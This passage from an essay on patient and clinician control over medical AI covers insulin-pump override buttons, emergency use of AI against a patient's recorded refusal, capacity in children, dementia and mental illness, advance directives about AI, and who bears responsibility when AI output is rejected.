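| **Time with high glucose** | 72% | 15% | 25% |

A typical user therefore steps in about once a day. In the CHRIS health study, hardly anyone changed a consent choice. Insulin users can see their glucose on a phone and make a change with one tap, and the change ends by itself. Patients might use other controls over AI more if they worked the same way.

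People press Boost because their glucose is already high, and Ease-off because they expect it to fall, so the table doesn't show that Boost causes high glucose or that Ease-off causes low glucose. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* (Ware, Wilinska and colleagues, 2022) has the same problem. It compared days with and without Boost for 76 people in clinical trials. Time with low glucose was almost identical (3.2% and 3.3%), while time in the target range was lower on Boost days (69%, against 79%). Boost doesn't seem to cause extra lows, though a comparison of whole days could miss a low that came after midnight. Neither study can show whether overriding the algorithm improves glucose control. To find out, researchers would have to give the buttons to a random selection of users.

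The review *Closed-loop systems* reports that people who manually request more doses spend more time in the target range. But many of those requests are presumably ordinary mealtime doses, so this is little evidence about overrides.

How a user overrides the algorithm probably matters more than how often. Boost works through the algorithm, which can still reduce insulin as glucose falls, while a manual dose bypasses it. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that these systems cannot make up for an excessive dose given because carbohydrates were overestimated. In the data from Royston and colleagues, the one severe low with Boost on came after the user had also given too large a manual dose.

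Some people enter false information when a system lacks the control they want. In interviews for *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, a woman who used an open-source system described entering "fake carbs" for food she had not eaten so that it would react more aggressively. This may work, but the algorithm then calculates from false data, and a doctor who later reads the log will see meals the patient did not eat.

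An agent that adjusts a heart failure patient's diuretic could offer something like Ease-off. A patient facing a long train journey could ask for a lower dose that day, within limits his cardiologist has set, and the agent would keep monitoring his weight. If he could only switch the agent off, he would have to choose between needing the toilet often during the journey and going without the agent.

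### When the patient is unconscious

A confused patient may not notice that her insulin pump is giving the wrong dose. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* (Avari, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), guidance for UK hospitals, recommends stopping the pump and immediately giving insulin another way if a patient is acutely unwell or confused, or has impaired consciousness. Staff should check unconscious patients for devices, which are usually on the arm or abdomen. Even if a patient is well enough to keep using a pump, staff should switch off the algorithm unless the diabetes team specifically advises otherwise.

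These clinicians are setting aside a patient's permission for AI to act because she can no longer supervise it. That rule is sensible for any AI whose safety depends on the patient noticing problems, but poor for software that hospital staff supervise, which may be most useful when the patient can't speak. Following the rule also requires someone to take over from the AI. Avari and colleagues surveyed organisations that run 104 UK hospitals. During weekday working hours, all of them had diabetes specialists who knew the technology, but only 54% had them at weekends.

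A restriction on AI creates the opposite problem. Doctors may generally treat an unconscious patient without consent if delay would be dangerous, unless they know of a valid refusal. Hospitals have similar exceptions for opening restricted records. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, the usual safeguards are a stated reason, an automatic log and a later review. In Switzerland, an interviewee for *What's the best way to document information concerning psychiatric patients?* described having to give a justifiable reason, such as an emergency, before opening a protected psychiatric file.

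Emergency access for AI should be narrower, because a person can usually do the work instead. Imagine a man who has recorded that he wants no AI in his care. He arrives unconscious at three in the morning with a suspected stroke. The hospital has software that looks for blocked arteries on brain scans, and the radiologist on call is forty minutes away. Staff could reasonably set aside his refusal if:

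- they cannot ask him, or anyone entitled to speak for him, in time;
- waiting for the radiologist would put him in danger;
- nothing suggests that he meant the refusal to apply even in this situation.

The override should cover that scan and then expire, like the time-limited pass in Muslim and Grégoire's design for emergency access to records. The radiologist should still read the scan on arrival, and someone should tell the man afterwards what the software did. If he were awake and had capacity, the doctor would have to let him choose between using the software now and waiting forty minutes for a radiologist, because an emergency does not by itself take away the right to refuse.

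Yu also wants exceptions that depend on the risk, and rejects the claims that consent must always come first and that safety automatically outweighs autonomy. Yu would judge a safeguard by whether it works in the conditions where the patient needs it. For example, a hospital that promises human-only care could check how long a scan waits for a radiologist at three in the morning.

### Children, dementia and illness that comes and goes

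In an October 2026 commentary, Yu asks who decides when patients, relatives, clinicians and institutions disagree, which is a harder question than whether a patient may refuse AI. Yu doesn't answer it, and the answer probably differs between groups of patients.

Parents usually decide for young children. In the insulin data, carers did this often, typically using Boost 6.2 times a week for children aged 1 to 6, a higher rate than in any other age group. Deciding for teenagers is harder, because they may be comfortable with AI when their parents are not. A fifteen-year-old who has managed her own pump for two years may understand it better than her father. Many legal systems give weight to a minor's views according to her maturity, and a clinic could do the same by asking both the teenager and the parent what the pump does and what could go wrong. If they disagree about software that neither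 has used, having a clinician review its actions beforehand might satisfy both.

Suppose Ruth develops dementia at 81. Capacity depends on the decision, so she might be able to say she wants her own doctor but be unable to weigh the risks of automated dose changes. Her permission for automated renewals would lapse at the first yearly check-up where she could not confirm it, and her renewals would go back to prior review. Her refusals should not lapse in the same way, because AI could then enter the part of her care where she least wanted it when she could no longer object.

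If Ruth has appointed someone to make health decisions for her, that person would normally speak for her and should be guided by what she would have wanted, not by their own opinion of AI. If she has appointed nobody, the law in some places lets a close relative decide, and in others the doctor decides in her best interests after consulting the family. A representative probably could not stop the doctor from consulting AI, since Ruth herself has no general right to prevent it.

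Software also has to identify who is giving it instructions. *Users' perspectives on a demonstration to increase shared access* describes a project that encouraged relatives of older patients to use their own accounts instead of logging in as the patient. Staff thought separate accounts were right, but recognised that an abusive relative could misuse those too. If Ruth's son used her password to let AI change her doses, the log would record that Ruth had agreed. If he used his own account, it would at least record that the permission came from him. Separate accounts would not help patients whose families find the portal too difficult, and Yu points out that the people who could benefit most from such rights are often the least able to exercise them.

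Mental illness can make a person's wishes change quickly. Suppose a man with bipolar disorder lets an agent book the regular blood tests that lithium requires. He becomes manic, feels wonderful and tells it to cancel them. While he was well, he could have recorded that the agent should refer any such request to his psychiatric nurse. People sometimes call this a Ulysses contract, after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast to hear the Sirens safely. The nurse still has to talk to him, because a manic person may still have the capacity to decide, and he may have a good reason for changing his mind.

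A clinic can avoid many arguments about capacity by treating requests for more human involvement differently from requests for less. A patient who refuses AI because he believes his neighbours control it can see a doctor instead, and nobody has to decide whether his delusion invalidates the refusal. If he asks for AI to act with less human checking, the clinic should speak to him first. This approach works only if a clinician is available and the patient accepts one. Someone who distrusts doctors and will only talk to software would need a proper capacity assessment, and cutting off the software might end his care.

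### Can an advance directive bind future AI?

An advance directive records what a person wants if she later loses capacity. In England and Wales, an adult can use one to refuse a specified treatment, and doctors must follow it if it is valid and applies to the situation. She cannot use one to demand a treatment. The legal force of a directive about AI would therefore depend heavily on its wording:

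- "Do not give me insulin through an automated pump" has a good chance of being binding, because the pump delivers the treatment.
- "Do not use AI in my care" is much less certain, because it mostly concerns how doctors choose a treatment. They should take it into account as a wish, but it may not bind them.
- "A human must make every decision" asks for a service, so it probably would not bind a hospital that could not provide one.

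Directives can also become outdated when technology changes. English law allows doctors to depart from an advance refusal if they have reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances the patient did not anticipate would have changed her decision. Someone who refuses AI in 2026 because it makes too many mistakes might have accepted a far more accurate system in 2046. Ruth's refusal would be more likely to still apply, because it doesn't depend on the software's accuracy. Patients should therefore record their reasons as well as their instructions.

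Advance permission needs more caution than advance refusal. If Ruth wrote that AI may manage her blood pressure tablets for the rest of her life, she would be agreeing to systems that nobody has built yet. Her representative and her doctor should treat her statement as evidence that she was comfortable with AI, and decide about each new system when it becomes available.

### Who is responsible afterwards

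Some clinicians in the Indiana trial strongly objected to patients withholding information because they did not want to be responsible for unsafe care, according to HealthExec's *Study finds almost half of patients withhold information in their EMR*. Doctors may well object to patients refusing AI for the same reason.

Informed refusal, in which the doctor explains the risks of saying no, is part of the answer. In *Truman v. Thomas*, a 1980 case about a woman who died of cervical cancer after not having a smear test, California's supreme court held that a doctor must tell a patient the material risks of declining a recommended test. Courts have not settled whether this duty extends to an AI reading of a scan. Doctors would be prudent to assume that it does where good evidence shows that the software finds cancers radiologists miss. They should describe that evidence without exaggerating it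 to change the patient's mind.

The doctor should also record what the software recommended at the time, what she told the patient about the risks, what care she offered instead and when someone will check the result. A signed form with only the words "patient declined AI" would show little about whether the patient understood.

If the rejected AI was right, responsibility depends largely on who rejected it. A patient who had capacity and was well informed when she refused generally cannot blame the doctor for respecting her choice. But the doctor still has to provide the alternative competently. If Ruth declines an AI reading of her scan and the radiologist misses an obvious tumour, her refusal does not excuse the radiologist.

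If the doctor rejected the AI's output, courts would generally ask whether a reasonable doctor could have done so with the information available then. Being wrong is not enough to make her negligent. In practice, hindsight will count against her, because the record will show that she rejected the right answer. As the software improves, she will also need better reasons to reject its output. California's vetoed bill to protect clinicians who override AI was partly meant to reduce the pressure to accept its output.

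If a doctor overrides a patient's restriction on AI, but the AI was right and the patient recovered, the patient may have no injury to sue over, even if the doctor had no good reason for the override. The review that follows emergency access may therefore be the only check on such overrides, and someone outside the doctor's team should carry it out. If the AI was wrong, the hospital would have to justify both using it against the patient's wishes and relying on its output.

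When a patient overrides an AI action and is harmed, the maker of the system may blame her. That is fair if she ignored a clear warning, but much less fair if the system let her choose a dangerous setting with one tap. To tell which happened, investigators need a log that separates her changes from the algorithm's and records any warning she saw.
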